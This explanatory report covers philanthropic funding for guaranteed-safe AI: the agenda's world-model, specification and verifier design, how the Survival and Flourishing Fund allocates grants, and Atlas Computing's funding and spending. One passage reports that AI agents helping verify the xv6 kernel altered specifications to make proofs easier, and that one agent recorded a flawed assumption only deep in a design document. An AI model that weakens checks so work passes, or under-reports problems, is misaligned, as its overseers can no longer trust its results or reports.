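# Philanthropic grants for provable and guaranteed-safe AI

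## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what do grants for it pay for?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an AI safety research agenda that aims to provide quantified assurance, ideally a mathematical proof, that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour before a model's release and the developer fixes what they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the agenda and argued that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. Private donors have funded some of the research and some of the software it depends on, and the two are easy to confuse in a list of grants.

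One example is a driverless car. If it covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Once other drivers get used to such cars and start cutting in front of them, the earlier mileage is no longer a reliable guide to how often the car will fail.

### World model, specification, verifier

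Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It must include every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, should err towards allowing too many possibilities. The *safety specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable. It encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The *verifier* is a procedure for proving that the system meets the specification, or for bounding the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world behaves as the model describes.

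Programmers who verify ordinary software can often do without the first component because they only want to relate inputs to outputs, such as showing that for any list of names, the program returns the same names in alphabetical order. But whether a piece of medical advice hurts someone depends on what happens after the system gives it, so a specification that mentions harm needs some model of what happens next. The AI system itself can stay a black box if the verifier can show that each output is acceptable.

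Guarantees vary in strength, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to randomised test templates. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to find one that breaks the system. At level 6, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but there is no measure of how much remains unchecked when it stops. Level 8 provides that measure. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the case where that limit is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They grade world models and specifications on separate scales, and even a level 9 proof gives weak assurance if the world model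 is poor.

### A tank that must not overflow

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A learning program controls the valve to save heating energy, and nobody knows beforehand what behaviour it will learn.

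Here the flow rates are the world model, and the rules about the level and the valve are the specification. The verifier is an algorithm that treats the system as a game between the valve and the water. For every state, it computes whether the worst case the flow rates allow could force a violation. It then produces a "shield", a small program that blocks any valve command after which a violation could be forced.

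The upper limit comes from a simple calculation. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres a second come in and nothing goes out, so the level rises by 6 litres. Starting from 93 litres, it reaches 99, but starting from 94 it reaches 100, and the specification requires less than 100. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Between that limit and a similar one near the bottom of the tank, the learning program can take any action.

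*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) considers a tank of any size. The maximum level is M, the present level is x, and the longest time between two decisions is T. The controller may choose any net flow f that is no greater than (M − x)/T. After a time t, no longer than T, the level is x + ft, which cannot exceed x + (M − x) = M. This one line of algebra covers every tank, every permitted starting level and any number of decisions in a row, which no number of test runs can do.

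The proof relies on the world model to describe how real water behaves. Suppose the mains pressure rises and the inlet delivers 3 litres a second. The shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would need to hold 102, so it overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. Alshiekh and colleagues include this limit in their mathematics. In their game, any state in which the water departs from the assumed flow rates counts as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in worlds that fit the model. A leak or a faulty gauge would also void the guarantee.

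Engineers have a partial remedy. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes monitors that check, while the machine runs, whether events still fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI, with a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when events don't fit. They also show how to discount a guarantee for doubt about its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, we can have a confidence of at least (1 − p)ⁿ in a proof over n steps. With p at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37 percent. The main objection to the agenda is that, while a tank's world model is a handful of numbers, no one may be able to write an adequate model for a system that talks to millions of people.

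### Why the money went to tools

Computer scientists practised formal verification long before anyone spoke of guaranteed-safe AI. It means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise written specification. They often write the proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step. The method works but has been very laborious. The standard example is seL4, a verified kernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives its size as 8,700 lines of program and around 165,000 lines of proof. One later feature required about a person-year of re-verification. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the original effort at about 22 person-years.

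If a kernel of that size takes 22 years of expert labour to verify, nobody is going to verify an AI system's output by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even simple properties of software is very burdensome, and propose that AI systems do most of the work. People would not have to trust the AI system that writes the proofs, because proofs that are hard to find can still be checked mechanically, by a program that can be a few hundred lines of code that people have read. If nine out of ten of the AI system's attempts are nonsense, the checker rejects them and only computing time is wasted.

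Applicants made this case to donors. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page pitch from Atlas Computing, a nonprofit founded in 2023, argues that cost had confined formal verification to the simplest or most critical subsystems and that AI could spread it in "years not decades". The pitch lists the tools to build: software that drafts specifications from plain language, software that helps people compare specifications and find their gaps, and software that writes programs from specifications and proves them correct. Donors who can't fund work indefinitely also have a financial reason to favor this approach. Safety tests have to be paid for again with each new model, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the spending on specifications and proof methods to be needed only once and to serve many systems.

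The bet that AI would make proofs less work now looks good. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that, working with AI agents, they verified xv6, a complete small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but they did not need to read it because Rocq checked it. The comparison with seL4, which took 22 person-years, is rough. Both men are specialists, they planned the proof in detail themselves, and their theorem does not cover leaks of information between programs or guarantee that the system ever produces an output. Still, the gap is too wide for those differences to fully explain.

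Their experience also shows that the difficulty moved to the specifications. Early in the project, agents would alter a function's specification to make the proof easier. Near the end, the researchers learned that their theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that the disk was in its original state after each restart, not in the state the crash had left it in. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof, which was valid but proved the wrong statement. Donaldson notes more generally that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. For a donor who wants to fund what is scarce, good specifications now look like a better purchase than proofs.

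### Other things called verification

In grant lists "verification" has at least two further meanings. One comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework partly on how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations of nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses verification to check that nobody is using AI chips for prohibited work such as large-scale training, and requires owners to power down any chips for which inspectors cannot confirm this. Some of the methods are hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in or around a chip that enforce or prove limits on its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that most verification approaches need years of research before they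 can be used, which is one reason donors see an opportunity to fund it. Confirming that a data centre trained no forbidden model does not show whether the permitted models behave well.

The other meaning is mathematical. A proof assistant can check a theorem about prime numbers as readily as one about a valve. A focused research organization, which is a nonprofit team funded for a fixed term, develops Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Funding Lean may help guaranteed-safe AI a good deal, but a donor can fund it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

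Adding these sums together would make the agenda look much richer than it is. The totals therefore use three labels.

| Label | What the grant pays for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Work on world models, safety specifications or verifiers, meant to give a quantified assurance about an AI system's behaviour | A shield for a learning controller; a formal definition of harm |
| Tools | General means of writing and checking specifications and proofs | Lean; software that turns plain language into a specification |
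| Adjacent | Work with a related aim but without the three-part assurance | Hardware-enabled guarantees; treaty verification; AI made safe by design in other ways |

The borders between these categories are matters of judgment. Chips with provable limits on location or running time count as adjacent here, although Dalrymple and colleagues list them among the early results of their agenda. Such chips restrict where and for how long someone can run an AI system, but not what the system does while it runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a broader heading, "guaranteed safety by design", which includes turning what a neural network has learned into verified code. That work is core if the code governs an AI system's behaviour. Verifying ordinary software such as xv6 goes under tools because it contributes techniques to the agenda.

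This report labels unrestricted grants by the recipient's stated purpose. Atlas Computing describes external safeguards that check AI output against a specification in its launch announcement, so an unrestricted grant to Atlas is "core". A grant to Atlas solely for a specification editor would be "tools".

### How the money moves

Funders call unrestricted money *general support*, while a *project grant* pays for one described piece of work. In a *request for proposals*, a funder publishes what it wants done and chooses among the applicants. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, funded Donaldson's project this way in 2026, through a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

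The *receiving charity* is the registered organization that legally takes a grant on a project's behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, will not recommend a grant to an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that accepts and administers the money. Its older application form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, has a separate section on the receiving charity and its American tax status. A single gift can involve several names. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's 2025 grant list includes $79,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for the Agent Foundations Field Network, with Ashgro, Inc. as receiving charity and "General support of Algorithm Design" as the purpose. A search of charity accounts for the network's name alone could miss this grant.

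A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The public record may name only the charity that holds the account, not the donor.

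## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose verification work, and what has it funded?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has opened special grant rounds for AI-chip hardware, climate change and animal welfare, but never one for formal verification. Verification projects therefore have to enter its general rounds, where they compete with policy institutes, biosecurity labs, journalism fellowships and longevity research. The group of evaluators changes from round to round.

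Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that he had donated through another charity. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the last round of 2019 at $2.01 million. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in the main round of 2026.

### A Speculation Grant comes first

An applicant fills in a single form, which enters the project in the next round and requests a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that one person, called a Speculator, can approve. Even applicants who are in no hurry have reason to want one, because only a Speculation Grant guarantees that evaluators will consider the application. Evaluators can add an application directly, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare. Over 95 percent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had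 received a Speculation Grant. Because this figure excludes applicants whom every Speculator turned down, it isn't the success rate for all applicants.

In February 2025, about forty people, called Speculators, could approve speculation grants from a total of about $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A Speculator's budget is typically $400,000. It is a spreadsheet entry that records how much of the Speculator's advice the fund plans to take, and the Speculator never receives the money. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who got $200,000 to direct, invited readers of his blog to pitch charities to him.

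The Speculators who have agreed to be named publicly include David Dalrymple and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. So at least two people committed to the agenda can propose verification projects to the evaluators on their own authority. The public grant list doesn't name Speculators, so readers can't tell from it whether they have done so.

Each grant reduces the Speculator's budget, which then recovers by an amount that depends on what the next round's evaluators think of the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains the rule with an imaginary Speculator called Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the "Beta Institute". The software measures her grant against the best dollar in the whole round, which counts as exactly $1. Suppose that by this measure her $50,000 was worth $33,000. Tallinn chooses how much to put back into all the Speculators'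 budgets together, and dividing that sum by the total measured value of their grants gives a multiplier, k. Then:

new budget = old budget − grant + k × measured value

With k = 3, Alice ends with $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000, compared with $183,000 if k = 1. If she also serves as an evaluator, the software removes her own scores before evaluating her grant.

The rule rewards Speculators for guessing what the next evaluators will like. A Speculator who keeps backing work on proofs while the evaluators doubt its value will lose influence, although Speculators are free to do so.

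A Speculation Grant works as an advance. If the advance is Y and the round later recommends a total of Z, the applicant receives a further Z − Y. If Y is larger than Z, the applicant receives nothing more but doesn't have to pay back the difference.

### How scores become dollars

Tallinn devised the next stage, the S-Process, with Oliver Habryka and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders use an app that simulates grant-making.

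The evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, read the applications and enter a marginal value function for each one, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The function usually falls as funding rises, because the first $50,000 might keep a researcher employed while the tenth $50,000 might pay for something the project hardly needs. The evaluators meet several times to discuss the applications and adjust their functions as they go. Tallinn enters his own functions, showing how much he values deferring to each evaluator. The software computes an allocation from both sets of functions. Tallinn can adjust the result, and he has the final say on every grant.

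In an invented example of this design, a funder has $300,000 and trusts three evaluators equally, so each directs $100,000. A proof lab and a policy group apply for money. The table shows how much each evaluator values each successive $100,000 of funding, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Invented scores | Proof lab, first $100,000 | Policy group, first $100,000 | Policy group, second $100,000 | Policy group, third $100,000 |
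|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ana gives her $100,000 to the proof lab and Ben gives his to the policy group. Chloe would now fund the policy group's second block, which she scores at 6 and still prefers to the proof lab. The lab ends up with $100,000 even though two of the three evaluators think it deserves nothing.

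Suppose one evaluator held the average opinions and directed the whole $300,000. The policy group would get all of it, because even its third block scores 4, while the lab's first scores only 3. The lab would get nothing, despite Ana's enthusiasm for it. Under delegation, the lab's grant depends on how much money the funder trusts Ana to direct. If he let her direct only $50,000, the lab would get $50,000.

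Larks, a past participant who described the process on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that an application one evaluator really likes will get funded even if the others dislike it, unless they change that evaluator's mind. Larks adds that evaluators can end up funding surprising things because other people may already have funded all of the evaluators' favourites.

In the real process, evaluators have worked in three tracks since 2024. The Main Track has six evaluators, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track covers how AI can strengthen freedom without concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers how AI can empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their applications for either of the smaller tracks, but evaluators on every track can consider every eligible application. The software also creates a simulated average evaluator, much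 like the bottom row of the table, and gives it some money to allocate. An applicant's total is the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and the simulated evaluator.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add money in proportion to what the grantee raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives 0.5, 1 and 3 as example rates. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way got a boost from the algorithm, which credited them with the outside money they would have to raise. Grantees must raise that money to collect the pledges shown in the grant list. At a rate of 3, a grantee with a $300,000 pledge needs $100,000 from other donors to collect all of it, and at 0.5 it needs $600,000.

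### Topos Institute, a case of narrow support

Topos Institute is a nonprofit that develops category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, and software for building formal models. It got $213,000 in the 2024 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes the whole sum to the Freedom Track. The Main Track, the Fairness Track and the simulated average evaluator each recommended $0. A Speculator had already advanced $120,000, so $93,000 remained to be paid.

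If the fund had relied on average opinion alone, it would apparently have given Topos nothing. But an evaluator may give zero because someone else has already given enough. The published figures are also for tracks, not individual evaluators, so anywhere from one to three evaluators may have backed the grant.

The pattern returned in 2025, when $211,000 of the $220,000 recommended for Topos came from the Freedom Track. By then, Freedom Track funding was a weak sign of a grant's purpose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions had become less meaningful. The three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $13.99 million of recommendations, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. The six Main Track evaluators accounted for $14.97 million,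 so on average each Freedom Track evaluator recommended nearly twice as much as each Main Track evaluator.

Support from a few people can also disappear when the evaluators change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its grants, which makes it easy to trace its funding of Topos.

| Year | Outright grants to Topos | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $450,000 | none |
| 2022 (two rounds) | $1,050,000 | none |
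| 2023 (two rounds) | $73,000 | none |
| 2024, S-Process | $213,000 | none |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $400,000 | none |
| 2025 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 2026 | $225,000 | $418,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,611,000** | **$438,000** |

The institute's income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund fell by 93 percent between 2022 and 2023, even though the fund more than doubled its giving. In the second round of 2023, the institute got $4,000. Such changes make it hard for a research institute to plan. The fund warns applicants that a past grant doesn't guarantee another, and that different people with different opinions are likely to read their next application.

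The total should also be discounted because $1,573,000 of the outright money came before 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared and the agenda got its name. Outright grants since then come to $1,038,000. The total also excludes a further $295,000 that Topos received in 2020 from Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, another donor, which the fund lists as "conditional support".

The $400,000 came from the Initiative Committee, a small group in which Tallinn, Critch and Eric Rogstad, an adviser to the fund, discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* explains that the group takes no applications and approaches people itself. In 2024 it gave Topos $300,000 to develop CatColab, its modelling software, and $100,000 in general support. The committee's grants that year add up to about $16.6 million, compared with $19.86 million from the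 S-Process round, so Tallinn has a second large funding channel that is closed to applications.

Most of the Topos money belongs under "tools" in this report's counting scheme. Even that is generous, because guaranteed-safe AI uses formal models but Topos's mathematics also has many uses far from AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside tally, puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million under AI and lists "math research" among the other causes.

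### Max Tegmark's group and James Payor

In the second round of 2023, the fund recommended $223,000 in general support for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark is a physicist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and is president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute was also a funder in that round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Tallinn alone as the source of this grant. Because the grant is unrestricted, its "core" label is based on Tegmark's stated interest in provable safety.

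Tegmark's group may have received more than $223,000. The fund's announced total for the round included a "unilateral grant from Jaan Tallinn to MIT" on top of the S-Process amounts. The $223,000 figure excludes that grant because the description doesn't identify a group.

Support for James Payor, an independent researcher, followed a quite different pattern from support for Topos. In 2025 the evaluators recommended $202,000 for his research, with $105,000 from the Main Track, $34,000 from the Freedom Track and $63,000 from the simulated average evaluator. His support was broad enough that averaging the evaluators' views still produced a recommendation for him. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he had already received a $210,000 Speculation Grant. Because this advance was larger than the recommendation, he was due nothing more and kept the extra $8,000. The public grant list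 shows $202,000, so totals based on it undercount his funding by $8,000.

The list gives the purpose of the 2025 grant only as "research led by James Payor". The 2026 grant, for $207,000, is listed as "Formal Verification Foundations Research led by James Payor". That wording describes a general method and no AI system, so the 2026 grant counts as "tools". The 2025 grant probably does too, assuming he was doing the same work.

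### The 2026 round and Dustin Moskovitz

Before the main round of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $14 million to $28 million. It now puts the total at $63.64 million. Much of the difference comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The list names Tallinn and Moskovitz as joint sources for seventy entries and gives their respective amounts in the same order as their names.

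If the entries are read in that order, they add up to about $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $25.1 million from Tallinn, plus $9.0 million in matching pledges listed with Tallinn's amounts. Their sum, $63.1 million, is close to the announced total. Moskovitz thus provided more than half of the outright money in a process that Tallinn had built and, until then, largely paid for.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has its own staff and grantmaking process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Moskovitz, not Coefficient Giving, as the source of the money, but this does not establish which account or organization it passed through. These grants do not show that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind without evidence that its staff chose them.

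Here are the entries most likely to concern verification, leaving aside Atlas Computing, whose $2,776,000 is core.

| 2026 grantee | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Matching pledge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, Lean Verification for Safe AI | $35,000 | none | $40,000 | Core, judging by its title |
| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 | none | Tools |
| Topos Institute | $6,000 | $219,000 | $418,000 | Tools |
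| Ulyssean | $92,000 | $246,000 | none | Adjacent, provisionally |
| Trustless TEE | $344,000 | $830,000 | none | Adjacent, provisionally |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $243,000 | none | Unclassified |

The Stanford project is the only one of the six whose listed purpose combines a proof assistant with AI safety, and it received the least money. Its title doesn't make clear whether the researchers verify AI systems or the programs that AI systems write. Either could count as core if the proof governs what an AI system may do.

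Ulyssean's listed purpose is "AI verification and security tools", where "verification" is again ambiguous. The fund lists TamperSec, a company that also took part in its 2024 hardware round, under "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection". In that entry, "AI verification" evidently means checking how people use chips. Ulyssean's entry also pairs verification with security, which suggests the same meaning, though a description of its product would be stronger evidence. In 2025 Ulyssean received $186,000, all from the Freedom Track, so its support was as narrow as Topos's.

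A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields programs and data from the rest of the machine. If Trustless TEE works on what its name suggests, its work can help show that a particular program ran on a particular chip, but not that the program was safe.

Oath Technologies affects the totals most, but its entry is the least informative, giving the purpose only as "General support of Oath Technologies". Its $2,975,000 was the second-largest award in the round, after the one to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. It was also Tallinn's largest outright grant, followed by Atlas Computing's. The receiving charity, Convergent Research, also received Atlas Computing's grant and is the parent of the Lean organization, but it hosts projects in many sciences, so the connection is weak evidence that Oath works on verification.

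The three clear verification entries, Stanford, Payor and Topos, received $467,000 in outright grants, or 0.7 percent of the round. Adding Atlas Computing raises the share to about 5 percent, and adding Oath would raise it to nearly 10 percent if Oath builds verification tools. Any claim that the fund made a big move into verification in 2026 therefore depends on Atlas and Oath, and Oath is not counted here until its work is clear.

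Tallinn gave Payor only $9,000 and Topos only $6,000 outright, while Moskovitz gave the two a combined $417,000. The selection process could explain this difference. Once one donor's money has covered most of what the evaluators think a project can use, additional money from the other donor is worth less. Tallinn may instead have lost interest, but the split alone doesn't show that, and his $418,000 matching pledge to Topos makes it less likely.

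### What is known about the reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements describe its procedure in detail and list each grant's amount, receiving charity and purpose. They do not explain why the fund made the grants for Topos, Payor or Ulyssean, and the grant list does not explain those for Tegmark's group, Stanford, Trustless TEE or Oath. This is partly due to confidentiality. The fund tells applicants that it may show their applications to evaluators and other funders, but will not otherwise share the materials or its evaluations without their permission.

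Tallinn states philanthropic priorities, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund passes on as guidance. The fund says evaluators may support work outside these priorities and sometimes do. Speculators are also meant to balance the priorities against the fund's mission and their own reasoning. The priorities therefore only partly explain any one grant. A verification grant may reflect Tallinn's own interest in verification or his trust in someone who wanted to fund it.

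The funding decisions in which Tallinn is most directly involved have supported hardware and inspection at least as much as proofs. In 2024 the Initiative Committee, whose discussions he joins, made four grants totalling $900,000 for prototypes of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, three times what it gave for CatColab. In 2026 he promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which they would check one another for security risks such as leaks from a lab or an AI system escaping its test environment. He offered another $5 million if other funders contribute. The $5 million minimum is nearly twice what Topos has received outright since 2021. Both the hardware and the inspection work count as adjacent under this report's labels.

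The Freedom Track's evaluators could best explain the decision on Topos. Two of the three in both 2024 and 2025 were Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Nell Watson, a researcher in AI ethics. The third has stayed anonymous. The track's question about concentrated authority may have motivated them, since a proof that anyone can check reduces the need to trust whoever built the system. But that is an inference from the track's theme, and the crossing of track boundaries in 2025 weakens it.

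*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists some projects that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have supported with more money. The fund published these recommendations, which went beyond the amount Tallinn was paying for, so that other donors could take them up. But the evaluators would normally not have scored a verification project that no Speculator supported.

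## What did Atlas Computing raise, from whom, and what did it do with the money?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded Atlas Computing $2,776,000 in its 2026 round, the round's third-largest award. This exceeds everything on Atlas's public ledger up to April 2026. Readers can compare what Atlas told donors in 2024 with what it delivered by using the ledger and the progress reports its founder emails to supporters every few months.

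### From Protocol Labs to the first million

Before seeking funding for Atlas, which he founded and runs, Evan Miyazono earned a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech and then built the research arm of Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin storage network. According to Convergent Research's staff profile, *Evan Miyazono*, he also set up Protocol Labs' research grants programme and ran a venture studio there that launched three companies and two nonprofits.

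Evan Miyazono's special projects at Protocol Labs included a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture, according to his Schmidt Sciences grantee page. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, worked closely with him there. Dalrymple later pursued the same architecture at ARIA, a British government research agency, under the name Safeguarded AI. Atlas meant to build practical tools on Dalrymple's design and find users for them. In its launch announcement, Atlas said that Dalrymple was not an employee and that ARIA had given it no money.

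Atlas started in October 2023. By the time of the announcement it had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. It had no office and two staff, Miyazono and Daniel Windham, who led the software work.

Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, told supporters that "AI can have quantitative safety guarantees in scoped domains like other types of engineering". Atlas planned to show, in a few narrow fields, that AI products with such guarantees are easy and rewarding to build. It expected developers to then put more effort into products that help defenders more than attackers, and less into riskier abilities. Later work would fill the gaps between the fields, so nobody would have to solve all of AI safety at once.

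The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that an adequate world model is hard to write. This plan avoids that objection only while the fields stay narrow. The objection still applies fully to the gaps between fields, which come last in the plan.

The first field was software, where languages for writing specifications already exist. In a paper for policymakers, Atlas Computing cited an estimate that verified code in one project had cost about twice as much as comparable unverified code, and suggested that new tools could remove that difference. The second field was biochemistry, which has no such language. Atlas proposed a contest in forecasting toxicity, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes. It hoped that a list of a molecule's biological effects could serve as a specification. Success would be evidence that people can write objective specifications for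 physical things as well as programs.

Atlas Computing also argued to donors that even partial success would be worthwhile, because it would probably produce tools that help people review AI output. This fallback limits a donor's risk, but it also makes it hard to tell when the project has failed.

### The public ledger

Atlas keeps its accounts on Open Collective, a website where groups publish their income and spending. Another organization, Metagov, holds the money for Atlas as its fiscal host. As of April 2026, Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* listed $2,070,077 raised and $1,902,970 spent, leaving $167,107.

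| Donor on the ledger | Amount | Giving since | Known grant it may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | April 2024 | Inference, likely: Speculation Grants of $800,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | March 2025 | None of this size |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | February 2025 | Inference, nearly certain: grant for a specification tool |
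| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | May 2024 | Inference, nearly certain: support mentioned in the launch announcement |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | July 2024 | None |
| Amazon | $75,000 | February 2026 | Inference, plausible: work on an Amazon code library |
| Good Forever Foundation | $40,000 | March 2025 | None |
| Banyan Collective | $16,000 | April 2024 | Inference, nearly certain: $15,000 reported in February 2024 |
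| Jesse Han | $15,000 | March 2026 | None |
| Earendil, LLC | $13,450 | February 2025 | None |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $10,000 | April 2025 | None |
| Tzu, the account's administrator | $1,316 | July 2025 | None |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | $14,311 | | |
| **Total** | **$2,070,077** | | |

About 65 percent of the money Atlas raised came through Silicon Valley Bank's donor-advised fund, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. All four pass on money for other donors, so the public accounts don't show who decided to give it.

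The largest entry in the ledger, $805,000 from Silicon Valley Bank's fund starting in April 2024, is the easiest of these to explain. It probably includes the $800,000 in Speculation Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that Miyazono reported as "in-flight" that February. No other entry that began in 2024 is large enough to include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's share of the first million. The remaining $5,000 could be a separate small gift through the same host.

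The evidence is weaker for Amazon's $75,000. In a February 2026 update, Miyazono announced a project to formalize a code library from Amazon's cloud division for arithmetic on very large numbers. Amazon's first gift dates from the same month. The timing and subject are consistent with Amazon funding the project, but the update doesn't name Amazon as a funder.

Some entries may not name the original donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Good Forever Foundation as the receiving charity for James Payor's grants, so the foundation evidently takes in money for other people's projects, and its $40,000 may have come from someone else. Earendil is a company that received $1,342,000 in the fund's 2024 hardware round. Its $13,450 is not a round sum and looks more like a reimbursement or a payment for work than a gift. Open Philanthropy has no entry, although Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing*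 records a $100,000 grant made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That money may be part of a donor-advised fund entry, or it may not be in the ledger at all.

Miyazono reported Banyan Collective's $15,000 in February 2024, but the ledger's entry for it begins in April. So "since April 2024" probably marks when the money reached this account, which may be after the donor gave it. The ledger may also leave out money that Atlas spent in its first months.

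### Why the 2024 grants are missing from the fund's list

Atlas first appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants in 2026, more than two years after Atlas's own announcement named the fund as a main supporter.

The $800,000 probably arrived, although "in-flight" money can still fall through. The announcement and the matching ledger entry support this, and Miyazono thanked the fund in a July 2024 update for helping to pay for Atlas's first report.

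A better explanation is that grantees keep a Speculation Grant even if the evaluators recommend less in the next round. The public list covers only what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended through the S-Process and the Initiative Committee. If the evaluators recommended nothing for Atlas, Atlas would have kept its $800,000, but the grant would not have appeared on the list. Payor's 2025 entry fits this explanation because it leaves out the extra $8,000 he had received in advance.

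But nobody has published what the evaluators thought of Atlas. They may have scored it at zero, perhaps because they believed it already had enough money, or Atlas may have withdrawn from the round. If they did score it at zero, the $2,776,000 two years later was a large reversal, though such reversals are not unusual when evaluators change.

It is also unknown who approved the advance. A Speculator's typical budget in early 2025 was $400,000, so if budgets were similar a year earlier, $800,000 would have used up two Speculators' entire budgets. Dalrymple is a Speculator and knew Miyazono well, but that doesn't show he approved the advance.

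### What the money bought

Most of Atlas's visible spending was on people. Mishaal Lakhani joined in July 2024 to run operations and events, and Bogdan Stanciu joined a month later to lead product work. Over the 24 months from April 2024, spending averaged about $79,000 a month.

Some of the money went to the Topos Institute. In April 2024, Miyazono was finalizing a contract for Topos to plan how to make formal methods much cheaper and easier to use. He expected a list of projects ready to start in May. The resulting report, on AI tools for people who do formal verification, came out quietly in July. A second contract paid for Windham and Shaowei Lin of Topos to build prototypes based on the report until the end of the year.

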